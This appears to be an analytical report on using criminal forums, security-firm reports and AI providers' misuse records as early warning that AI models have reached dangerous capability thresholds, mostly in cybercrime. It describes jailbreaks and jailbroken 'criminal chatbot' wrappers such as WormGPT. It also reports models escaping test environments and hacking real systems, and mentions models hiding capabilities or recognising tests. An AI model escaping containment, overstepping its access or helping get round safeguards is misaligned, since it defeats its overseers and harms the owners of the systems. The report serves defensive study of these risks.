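# Criminal forums, incident data and police reports as early warning of dangerous AI capabilities

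## Capability thresholds and the case for looking outside the laboratory

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a company or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Three of the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for abilities such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, the companies rely mainly on evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do. The developer or an outside tester usually runs these tests before release.

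Security firms, police forces and the AI companies' own abuse investigators also gather evidence outside the laboratory about attackers, their tools and their methods, which is known as threat intelligence. They read criminal forums, analyse the malicious software that intruders leave behind, and trace accounts that misuse AI models. If a new model makes attackers more dangerous, these investigators should eventually see some sign of it. It is much less clear whether they would see it early enough to provide an additional warning alongside laboratory tests. Most of the evidence on that question comes from cybercrime, because it is common and leaves many traces.

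### Two sets of thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Two of the four rows in its main table concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. According to a footnote, these specialists number in the hundreds.

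Another row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later on. The last row covers automated research. Anthropic counts that threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

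Anthropic labels a column in its table "Capability or usage threshold". "Usage" probably refers to the sabotage row, where the danger depends on both what the system can do and how much work people hand over to it. It does not mean use by criminals, and no row makes an observed pattern of misuse a trigger. The table lists threat intelligence among the protections, as one way to check whether users can jailbreak a model (trick it into breaking its own rules).

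There is also no row for cyberattacks, although most of the outside evidence concerns them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The company does test for hacking ability, and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall results of any model it had released, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports them separately from the evaluations under its scaling policy. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had kept the first Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and stated that the decision did not stem from the policy. Anthropic therefore does restrict models over cyber risk, but its scaling policy has no cyber threshold to compare with outside evidence.

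OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a capability threshold with three tiers. It uses the terms "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, and "zero-day", which is a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix.

| Tier | What the model can do in cyber offence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to active operations that use known attack methods |
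| 2 | Gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to scaling their operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| 3 | With tools, finds and builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

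A laboratory could in principle determine by itself whether a model meets Tier 3, by giving it hardened software and seeing what vulnerabilities it finds. Tier 2 depends partly on conditions outside the laboratory. A test can show that a model automates an attack from start to finish, but people who monitor small criminal groups are better placed to know whether a lack of automation was what held those groups back.

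### If-then commitments and tripwires

Both frameworks grew out of the if-then commitment, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and described in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer names a capability X and a set of risk mitigations Y, and promises to have Y ready for any model that has X, delaying deployment or development if necessary. His example is a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that determined users could not get that advice from it, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the learned parameters that make up the model). Part of the appeal is political. People who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, since the second group expects it to require little beyond some testing.

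*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls capability X a tripwire and proposes criteria for choosing one. There must be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm, and the mitigations must be hard enough to need preparing in advance. The capability must carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. Its description should be specific enough to guide the design of tests, and it should be a capability that might emerge fairly soon. Two of the paper's six candidates are about hacking: a dramatic boost to the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state, and a dramatic speed-up in finding or exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities.

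He argues that a model might be very useful to fraudsters, but that early incidents could prompt banks to spend more on detection, and the potential for fraud might shrink before the losses grew too large. Such a capability is therefore a weak candidate for a tripwire. When harm comes in many small pieces, society can learn from the early incidents. Advance commitments are for cases where learning that way would do too much harm. This suggests that outside signals work best for the risks that least need a tripwire. Serious cyberattack lies somewhere between fraud and pandemic weapons, which is a reason both to study it first and to be careful in generalising from it.

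A tripwire, in the general sense, is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action when it is met. But a capability can't be observed directly, so a capability tripwire needs a measurable proxy, and so far that has mostly been test results.

The "then" half of these commitments can be a serious burden for a company. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company was holding back its newest model, possibly past January, and limiting employees' use of it. The trigger he described was a shortfall that the company had found in its own safeguards. Its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, did not yet meet the standard that Anthropic thought more capable models needed.

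### What evaluations measure, and how they mislead

Karnofsky's primer describes the experiment that evaluators would run if they could. Recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and the AI model, and tell them to produce and release a particular weapon. Give a control group the same equipment, search engines and textbooks, but no model. The uplift is then the difference in success rates:

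uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Evaluators cannot test directly whether a model helps someone build a real weapon, so they use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play a future AI over a chat channel to learn where people get stuck. In 2024 the most common choice was a set of chemistry or biology questions, which is much cheaper. Answering such questions is strictly easier than the task they stand for, so a model that fails is probably far from the threshold, but a model that passes is not necessarily close to it. Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a pass does not establish that it has.

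A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. The same model may do far better with different prompts, further training or more tools, so testers have to work to draw out its abilities, a process they call elicitation. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

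Tests can just as easily overstate the danger a model poses. The model may have memorised similar problems from its training data. Even if it hasn't, it succeeds in a controlled setting, often with no defender watching and no need to get paid at the end. Karnofsky accepts that a model might pass even what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests anyone could practically run, without raising real-world risk. But there would then be no practical way left to check, so developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that the capability is there and act on it. Events in 2026 have narrowed the gap between test results and real-world capability for hacking. According to Johnson, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped their test environments over the summer, and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. Models can evidently break into live systems,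 but these incidents don't show whether criminals can make a business of it.

As models improve, easy tests stop being informative, and deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes a judgement call. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) followed what happened next through the company's filings with US securities regulators. On November 2 Anthropic disclosed that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration in its own development only after the fact. On November 10 it declared the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had seen extensive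 private data, had already called it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. These people could not agree on the date even though they had far better data than any outsider watching a criminal forum will have.

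### For and against outside evidence

The argument for looking outside the laboratory is that forum posts, banned accounts and intrusion records concern real attackers. They cover things that pre-release tests miss, such as new jailbreaks, home-made tools built around a model, and uses that no tester thought of. They also give some view of open-weight models, whose parameters are published. Anyone can run these models without the developer seeing how, and people keep modifying them long after the last official test. Much of this evidence comes from people outside the developer, whereas the company that wants to sell a model usually decides whether it is below a threshold. If Karnofsky is right that tests eventually run out, observed use is one of the few checks left. OpenAI already lists post-release monitoring among the inputs to its risk assessments.

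One weakness of outside evidence is that it appears only after people have begun to use a capability, whereas a threshold is supposed to bring in safeguards before then. For a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, the first confirmed incident could be the catastrophe. Competent attackers also hide, so those who are found may be less able. Criminals exaggerate what they are selling, and security firms have a commercial reason to exaggerate too. An investigator who finds an impressive attack often cannot tell whether it succeeded because of AI or because the attacker was skilled. Most cases are also far smaller than the harms that the frameworks address. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A confirmed case is good evidence that somebody has a capability, but a lack of confirmed cases is poor evidence that nobody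 has it.

### The underground ecosystem

Criminals trade tools, data, services and knowledge through a loose collection of forums, markets and chat channels known as the underground ecosystem. Much of the trade is in specialised labour. Some groups write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and let other criminals use it for a share of the takings. Other sellers offer stolen passwords, ready-made fake login pages, access to company networks they have already broken into, or help laundering the proceeds. This arrangement, called cybercrime as a service, lets a buyer with some money and little skill put together an attack from parts.

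A would-be criminal with an AI model should be compared with the same person using these markets, rather than a search engine. If a model helps a novice write a convincing fake login page, but the novice could have rented one cheaply, the uplift is small however impressive the test result. The service trade can also spread a new ability quickly. Once one skilled seller has worked out how to use a model and built it into a product, many buyers can benefit, perhaps without knowing that AI is involved.

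### From capability to signal

Five things have to happen before a dangerous capability becomes a public signal: the model exists, attackers get access to it, they adopt it, someone detects the use, and someone publishes. Given that the model exists, the chance of a signal from any one group of attackers is a product:

P(signal) = P(access) × P(adoption, given access) × P(detection, given adoption) × P(publication, given detection)

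Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four chances is one half. A single group then produces a public signal about 6% of the time, and among fifty independent groups, the chance that at least one does is about 96%. Real groups are not independent, since one good safeguard can block all of them at once, but the arithmetic suggests that monitoring a crowded criminal trade will be more productive than watching for a lone careful team. The delays at each step also add up, leaving defenders less time to act.

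A developer may have a capable model for weeks or months before the public does, as Anthropic's delayed release shows. During that time, criminal forums cannot reveal anything about the model unless someone has stolen it.

Whether attackers get access to a capable model now depends heavily on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme in which the generally available models block most cyber work, and security professionals who qualify can get more through three tiers of access. Attackers are left with jailbreaks, stolen or fraudulent accounts, or a weaker open-weight model. Few signs of criminal use may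 therefore mean that the safeguards are working, and reveal very little about what the model could do without them.

*They adopt it.* Criminals with a working method have little reason to change it, and a new tool has to beat services that are already cheap and familiar. They may have access to a tool for some time before adopting it, for ordinary reasons such as price, habit and distrust of the seller.

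*Someone detects it.* The AI company may notice the activity in its own records, a researcher may see an advertisement on a forum, or an investigator may find traces of a model in the evidence left by an attack. Each sees a different part of the activity. Model-written code can look much like human-written code, so someone may detect an attack without detecting that AI was used.

Whoever finds a case may not publish it right away. They may owe a client confidentiality, want to avoid tipping off the suspects, or be saving the case for a report months later. Until it is published, only the people who already hold the evidence know about it.

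## Monitoring criminal forums and markets

Criminal forums are the part of the underground that outsiders can read most easily. Most work like other message boards, where members start threads, answer questions, advertise goods and review what they have bought. Some are open to anyone, while others vet new members or admit them only by invitation. Readers can see what criminals want from AI models, what they complain about and what sellers charge them. It is harder to turn these posts into an indicator, a measurable sign that a model has crossed a threshold, and the result depends heavily on how researchers do it.

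### From forum to dataset

Monitoring starts with choosing which forums to watch. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. It covers forums open to anyone, including some for videogame cheating, romance scams and manipulating search rankings. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied only Dread, a large English-language forum reached through the anonymity network Tor. They began with its fraud community and listed the 20 other communities its members mentioned most. They then dropped general-purpose communities, the official channels of marketplaces and any community with fewer than 100 posts, which left nine communities in all.

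Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) got their data for *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* from Flare Systems, a threat intelligence company where one of them works. Flare covers 170 forums, including elite ones that vet their members.

A program then scrapes the chosen sites, paging through each forum's index and copying every thread. The Dread team did this without creating accounts or posting anything.

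Next, the researchers pick out the posts about AI. Hughes and colleagues searched for 13 terms, including "GPT" and "Claude" but also "model" and "prompt", and took the whole of any thread that contained at least one of them. The search returned 808,526 threads, but about seven in eight had begun before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of those may have picked up AI posts later, but many presumably matched because words such as "model" have other meanings. Dropping all the threads that began before then left 97,895.

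Sundriyal and colleagues used 32 narrower search patterns, which matched "GitHub Copilot" but not "copilot" by itself. Dupont and colleagues typed a question in plain English into Flare's AI search tool, which returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. After reviewing a summary of each, they kept 163, so the search had returned almost 80 times as many threads as they thought worth reading. The discarded threads included discussions of AI-made pornography and automated cryptocurrency trading, and long lists of free AI tools.

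Tens of thousands of threads are too many to sort by hand, so Hughes and colleagues used a topic model, software that groups texts with similar language without being given categories in advance. It produced 122 topics, of which 11 concerned AI, and none of the 11 exceeded 100 threads in a month. As a check, they looked at six boards that one forum had set aside for AI. The model left 43.7% of the threads there without a topic. This is a problem for early warning because a new kind of AI crime would probably start as a handful of unusual threads, the kind that such software leaves unsorted.

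They also had a small open-weight language model label every thread. It flagged 2,603 threads as being about "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing it to an AI model, or its criminal equivalent. About 80% of these were relevant. But the finer labels were almost always wrong, including the two most directly related to uplift: whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, and whether it had changed how they worked.

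Monitoring forums still requires people to read the threads. Two researchers analysed the 2,603 flagged threads and 600 others drawn at random, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The flagged threads alone would have given "a wholly misleading characterisation" of the forums, because the classifier was set up to find vibe coding. The random threads contained other uses of AI that were far more common. A system meant to detect unexpected developments should therefore include random samples, since a targeted search can only find what its designers thought to look for.

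### What the three studies found

| Study | Material | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 threads, 3,203 of them read closely | November 2022 to December 2025, later extended to July 2026 | Little disruption, mostly in spam, bots and some scams |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments on Dread | February 2018 to January 2026 | AI in 0.30% of content, mostly in the hacking community |
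| Dupont and colleagues | 163 threads with 2,264 messages, from 21 forums | January to July 2025 | A small core of innovators, still experimenting |

Hughes and colleagues found that forum members were very interested in AI, but that it had not much changed how cybercrime works. Members who could already program used chatbots to save time, much as they had once used search engines and cheat sheets. Beginners got little out of chatbots and usually did better with ready-made scripts. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find new vulnerabilities or make malware meaningfully better. AI had made more difference in schemes that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots, chatting to romance scam victims and filling websites with text to earn advertising money.

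They also concluded that safeguards were having some effect. After late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week.

Sundriyal and colleagues arranged the nine Dread communities as a chain of six stages: hacking skills, stolen card data, fraud techniques, forged identities, attacks on bank accounts and money laundering. AI terms appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, 62% of them in the hacking community at the start of the chain. The last two stages had eight between them. The small size of those communities does not explain the gap, because they would have had about 180 if their members had mentioned AI as often as the hackers did.

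People in the bank fraud community mostly post short offers, so they may use AI without discussing it. But the money launderers' posts draw more replies than those at any other stage, so the near-absence of AI from their conversations is better evidence that they were not using it much.

Sundriyal and colleagues propose watching the preparatory communities for early warning, since AI talk reached the last two stages only after a delay of more than a year. These communities are a reasonable place to look for new interests, but the same data could be read in very different ways. AI mentions on Dread rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT came out, from 1.4 to 29 a month, yet they are still a tiny part of the discussion there.

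Dupont and colleagues studied a more skilled group of forum members, and rated about 32% of their threads as showing high technical expertise. Yet these members still argued over basics, such as whether to jailbreak a commercial model or run a weaker one at home. They saw more promise in using AI for scams than for malware. In March 2025 the administrators of Exploit, one of the elite forums, opened an AI section at members' request. The researchers judged that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. They caution that some of the posts probably came from undercover security analysts maintaining their cover.

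### Why adoption might be slow

Hughes and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect slow adoption. They treat cybercrime groups as small technology start-ups, and borrow a model by Anderson and colleagues of how a criminal use of technology grows. In this model, the right conditions have to exist, and would-be entrepreneurs have to overcome barriers to entry such as a lack of skill. They then need a way to grow beyond the first experiments and get past any bottlenecks. Growth is easier if defenders are absent or ineffective, and it stops when the market is saturated, for instance because too many scammers are chasing the same victims.

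Criminals find most of this harder than legal start-ups do. They have no major outside investors to fund them through failed experiments. Rivals can cheat them, the police can shut them down, and legal technology companies compete for the people they need. As a result, they rarely invent anything fundamental and mostly adapt tools that others developed.

The researchers also argue that programming was never the main constraint. Most cybercrime runs on old scripts written by others. The hard part is the dull work of managing servers and customers, cashing out, and replacing banned accounts. If so, a model that writes code quickly gives these groups less uplift than you would expect from its test scores. A model that could reliably run the whole business would give them more.

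They called one end of the range the "Stand-Alone Complex", after a science fiction series. In this scenario, one person can buy a ready-made criminal operation and let AI agents run it. At the other end is "vibercrime", in which coding assistants make some jobs easier and bring in more amateurs, but the business stays the same. They saw hints of both, in fairly mundane forms.

Much of their case rests on not finding tools or guides for sale that reflect large technical gains from AI. If AI had brought such gains, they argue, somebody would be selling these products on the forums, because earlier innovations spread that way. This argument is persuasive for a criminal trade based on selling services, but less so for a skilled group that profits by keeping a method to itself.

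People may also stop discussing a method because it works. Threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because members had worked out how to do it. Threads about purpose-built criminal chatbots also declined, but because users had found the products disappointing and moved on to jailbreaking mainstream models. Someone monitoring only the number of threads could not tell these two kinds of decline apart.

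Another limit of the original sample is its end date, December 10, 2025. Successful technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve with a slow start, so early data look much the same whether adoption will stay slow or is about to speed up. The sample also predates the models of 2026, which were much better at programming and hacking.

Hughes and colleagues have since extended the data to July 10, 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The added period averaged about 11,000 new threads a month, up from 2,600 before. Changes in what the Centre collected may explain part of the increase, but an alarm based on the thread count would surely have gone off.

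Hughes and colleagues were much less alarmed after reading the new threads. From January, many forum members started using Claude, but mainly for ordinary programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who finished AI-assisted projects often couldn't make money from them. As of mid-2026, the researchers still saw no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime.

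This later check was less thorough than the original. The researchers read 575 threads, but the language model had selected 548 of them, a method they had found misleading when used alone. The check is good evidence that many criminals now code with AI, but weaker evidence that nothing more serious was happening.

### The security firms' picture

Security companies monitor many of the same forums, and some describe an established market. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) calls the criminal use of AI "highly integrated and mature", and counts over 22 million posts about it in the first half of 2026. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes services with price tiers, support channels and customer reviews, and concludes that criminals have moved from experimenting to doing business.

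Other firms disagree. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) warns that the trade "should not be mistaken for a stable or fully mature criminal market". Rapid7 thinks the demand is real, but many products are short-lived or deceptive, and most of the rest repackage existing models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes tools that its researchers had not validated, and reports that only a limited number of criminals were using generative AI for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up money or access.

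Much of the difference between Flashpoint's 22 million posts in six months and the 1,102 mentions on Dread in eight years comes from what was counted. Flashpoint uses automated language analysis on a huge collection that includes chat channels, where sellers repost the same advertisement repeatedly. Its report mentions "high-density spamming". Sundriyal and colleagues searched nine communities on Dread, an English-language site that hosts no sales. Hughes and colleagues counted threads, so a thread with a thousand replies counts once.

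Even the definition of the 22 million posts is a little unclear. The report describes them as posts discussing or advertising AI for criminal activities. Flashpoint's *Navigating AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), the blog post that announced the report, also describes them as posts about AI toolkits for criminal deployment, a narrower category. A post complaining about a news story on criminal use of AI might fit the first description but not the second.

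Counts of discussions can be misreported as counts of crimes, as happened with an earlier Flashpoint figure. TechRadar (2026) reported it as a 1,500% surge in illicit discussions of AI. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, gives the underlying numbers as roughly 362,000 mentions in November 2025 and over six million in December. The site is not a reliable source, but its numbers fit the percentage. Criminals' abilities cannot have grown sixteenfold in a month, so the jump must largely reflect something else, such as news, spam or a change in data collection. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026) then misreported the figure as a 1,500% surge in "AI-enabled cybercrime".

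If Flashpoint counted the same way in 2026, its 22 million posts average 3.7 million a month, well below the December figure. By the raw count, criminal interest in AI would have peaked at the end of 2025 and then dropped by more than a third, while Flashpoint reports that the threat matured over the same period. Flashpoint's explanation is that criminals increasingly run their own models privately and need the forums less. That may well be right, but if so, the number of posts is a poor guide to the danger, whether it rises or falls.

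Trellix relies on examples instead of counts, and the evidence for them varies in strength. The best documented is a service that disguises malware from antivirus programs and uses AI to vary each copy. Over five weeks the seller issued updates, received a public review and dealt with a support dispute, so there seems to be a real business behind the advertisement. The most alarming example is APEX AI, whose seller says it can take a company's web address and plan an entire ransomware attack. Trellix could not verify that it does this reliably, nor could it verify the technical claims made for two other services, MessiahGPT and DarkGPT. It still concluded that the services it had documented were in active use.

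Sophos also described a tool called Apex AI, whose seller Trellix thinks may be connected to the first seller. Anyone adding up different firms' findings could easily count the same product twice.

Flashpoint's chief executive said in the August announcement that the "only way to keep pace" is with primary-source intelligence, which Flashpoint sells. Trellix's recommendations include its own AI product. But Rapid7 and Sophos also sell security, and they reached more sceptical conclusions, so a firm's interests do not determine what it reports. Academics have leanings too. For example, Hughes and colleagues wrote that scenarios in which AI breaks out of containment "seem to be science fiction", a view that looks weaker after the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026.

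### WormGPT and the trouble with brand names

WormGPT's history is a good reason to be careful with product names. It appeared in 2023 as a chatbot for criminals with no safety rules, and got a lot of press. According to Rapid7, its creator shut it down that August. Other sellers took over the name, and the versions that analysts have examined share no code with the original. They are often thin wrappers that pass a customer's request to a commercial model such as Grok, along with instructions meant to get around its safeguards.

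In 2025, two years after the original closed, WormGPT was still the criminal AI product mentioned most often in the threads that Dupont and colleagues read. It appeared in 13 of the 50 threads about such products. The researchers counted 27 brands, 21 of which came up only once or twice. Some forum members dismissed all such products as scams.

Sophos had seen the excitement fade earlier. Its November 2023 research reported on ten such chatbots, but Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, published a year later, found only three new ones, of which one had a broken link and another seemed unfinished. Hughes and colleagues quote people claiming to have developed one heavily publicised chatbot, who said when they closed it that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak.

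Criminals still benefit from AI. Even a wrapper can write a convincing phishing email, and it improves whenever the model behind it does. But WormGPT shows that tracking these brands is a poor way to detect changes in capability. A serious improvement is more likely to reach criminals through a stolen account at a leading AI company or a new open-weight model.

### Counting talk or counting products

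Benoît Dupont has suggested a better measure than the volume of talk. As he explained in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, researchers could track the share of malicious products and services whose sellers say that they use AI:

share = (malicious products advertised as using AI) ÷ (all malicious products advertised)

Sellers have little reason to hide the use of AI, because it helps them stand out. Dupont thinks that if the share passed certain levels, which he did not quantify, observers could be more confident that criminals had moved from experiments to industrial use.

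Suppose, with invented figures, that someone monitors a group of forums for four months.

| Month | Posts mentioning AI | Malicious products on sale | Advertised as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2,000 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| April | 8,000 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| May | 3,000 | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| June | 1,500 | 500 | 100 | 20% |

Suppose that in April an AI company announces a powerful new model, forum members argue about it, and one seller's bot reposts an advertisement thousands of times. The raw count quadruples, although nobody has released a new product. By June the novelty has worn off and members talk less, but sellers have released 75 new products that include AI. The raw count is therefore at its lowest when the market has changed most. Dupont's share correctly stays flat in April and jumps in June. Sophos observed a similar argument in April 2026, when established forum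 members debated Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

In May, the share is misleading. It doubles with no new AI products because the police close a market that sold mainly older tools. A monitor can guard against this by publishing the numerator and denominator as well as the share. Small changes in the share also mean little. If the 500 products are a random sample from a larger market, a share of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

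Anyone building an indicator also has to decide what counts as one product. Hughes and colleagues describe work from 2023 by Lin and colleagues, who examined 212 services offering jailbroken models and found that they relied on eight underlying services. An indicator could therefore count 212 products or eight. A few busy users can also move any measure that ignores who is posting. On Dread, 8.8% of users wrote almost half of all posts and comments.

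Dupont himself says that "advertising does not mean adoption", and sellers can easily add an AI label to their products. Sophos describes a seller who advertised an update to Cobalt Strike, a well-known hacking tool, that could connect to Claude. Sophos thought that such integrations mostly added convenience, and that sellers were using the AI label to stand out. A rising share of advertisements with the label could therefore mean that criminals have better tools, or only that more sellers are using the label to attract buyers.

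For an AI company, a bigger drawback is that the share counts all products equally. A chatbot that writes scam emails counts as much as one that breaks into hardened systems without help. The share could reach 60% without any model coming near the most dangerous of OpenAI's cyber tiers, or stay at 5% while one seller offers a product that reaches them. To connect the share to a capability threshold, researchers would have to sort the products by what sellers claim they can do, then obtain and test a few of the most worrying ones. Lin and colleagues got access to the services they studied and used them to generate malicious code and phishing pages. Testing products is slower and legally riskier than counting them, but it provides evidence about what they can do.

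### What prices can reveal

Payments are better evidence of intent than talk, because somebody who pays for a tool probably means to use it. However, researchers mostly see asking prices, and Rapid7 warns that those for criminal AI services are only indicative. MessiahGPT's plans start at $8 a month and APEX AI costs $100, but the advertisements do not show how many people pay.

The market for stolen access to ordinary AI accounts is probably more informative, because the product is real and buyers know what it can do. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that Google's threat intelligence team found marketplace prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. SecurityBrief US describes this as a rise in average prices and reports sharply higher demand for access to Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro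 and Devin.

The doubling in the price of hijacked accounts could mean that criminals now find the leading models much more useful, or that fewer accounts are for sale. Supply would fall if AI companies got better at closing hijacked accounts, and the higher price would then be a sign of better safeguards. The number of accounts sold would help to separate the two explanations. If price and sales rise together, demand has probably grown, while a higher price with fewer sales suggests that supply has shrunk.

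An average price can also rise because buyers have switched to a more expensive product. Trellix found a bot on the Exploit forum that buys Claude session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. It pays according to the subscription tier and how much of the usage allowance is left, up to $2 for a basic paid account and up to $35 for the largest. If 10 of every 100 accounts sold cost $35 and the rest cost $2, the average is $5.30. If the number of $35 accounts rises to 30 in every 100, the average becomes $11.90, even though the price of each type of account hasn't changed. A switch to larger accounts would still be interesting, because running AI agents for hours uses a lot of allowance, but it is a different finding from a rise in the price of the same account.

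The buyers of these accounts may not all be planning cyberattacks, so their demand is weak evidence of how much the models help hackers. Hughes and colleagues found that many forum members wanted cheap premium accounts because they kept hitting usage limits, and that much of their coding was for legal jobs or hobbies. In June 2025 a seller on Exploit was asking $80 for access to a Google subscription that cost $250 a month, a discount that would attract many people who had no criminal plans for the model. Google has also seen campaigns that used thousands of compromised or fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its models.

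For some goods, a falling price is the worrying sign. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for an AI-made nude picture of a real woman, or $40 for 50. Hughes and colleagues point out that people pay for such pictures partly because safeguards make them hard to produce, so the price over time could measure how well the safeguards work. If a mainstream model started producing the pictures for anyone who asked, people would have little reason to pay a seller for them.

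The same reasoning could apply to hacking. In 2026 many forum members reported falling prices for software work and fewer freelance jobs, as one would expect if AI had made ordinary code cheap. Working exploits for well-defended systems have always required scarce expertise. If their price fell while sales held steady or grew, that would be a much stronger hint that a model was supplying this expertise than any number of posts about AI.

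## What AI companies see in their own users' activity

Forum posts show what criminals say about AI models and what they will pay for access, while the companies that run the models can see what people ask the models to do. Provider telemetry is an AI company's records of this use, including the accounts it has banned for misuse. A criminal can boast on a forum about a tool that doesn't work, but has to give a model a real task to get real help from it. However, each company sees only the use of its own models and decides for itself what to disclose.

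### From a flag to a published case

Many investigations start with a lead from software. Classifiers scan requests and answers for prohibited activity, and other checks look for signs that a new account belongs to a known group. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes four accounts that a North Korean group created on October 22, 2024, using internet addresses and domains that other researchers had already reported. Anthropic's systems banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

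Other leads take more human work to find. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking malware developer through Clio, a tool that analyses conversations in bulk while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic's staff also search for misuse without waiting for an alert, a practice called threat hunting. This is how they found a Chinese group that had used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets, including telecommunications companies and government databases.

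AI companies also get leads from outsiders. In 2026 a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a scam network in Cambodia, according to the Chinese news report *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), credits the research project All Eyes on Wagner with pointing the company to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

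Investigators then have to work out what the account is for. A single request often looks harmless because a security tester and a criminal may need the same code, and because some users split a project across many sessions to hide its purpose. So they read the account's activity as a whole, look for other accounts that share the same infrastructure, and compare what they find with outside reports on known groups.

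If a company concludes that a user has broken its rules, it bans the user's accounts, often in stages as it finds more of them. It may also warn victims, the authorities and other companies. Anthropic typically also uses what it learns to build new detectors, so each investigation changes what the company is likely to catch next.

Anthropic publishes only some of the misuse cases it finds. It describes those in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical misuse. The published cases can show that somebody has used a model in a certain way, but not how common that use is.

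### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to move from single cases to statistics in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what the user of each account had done, and the researchers matched the techniques in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, or aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data.

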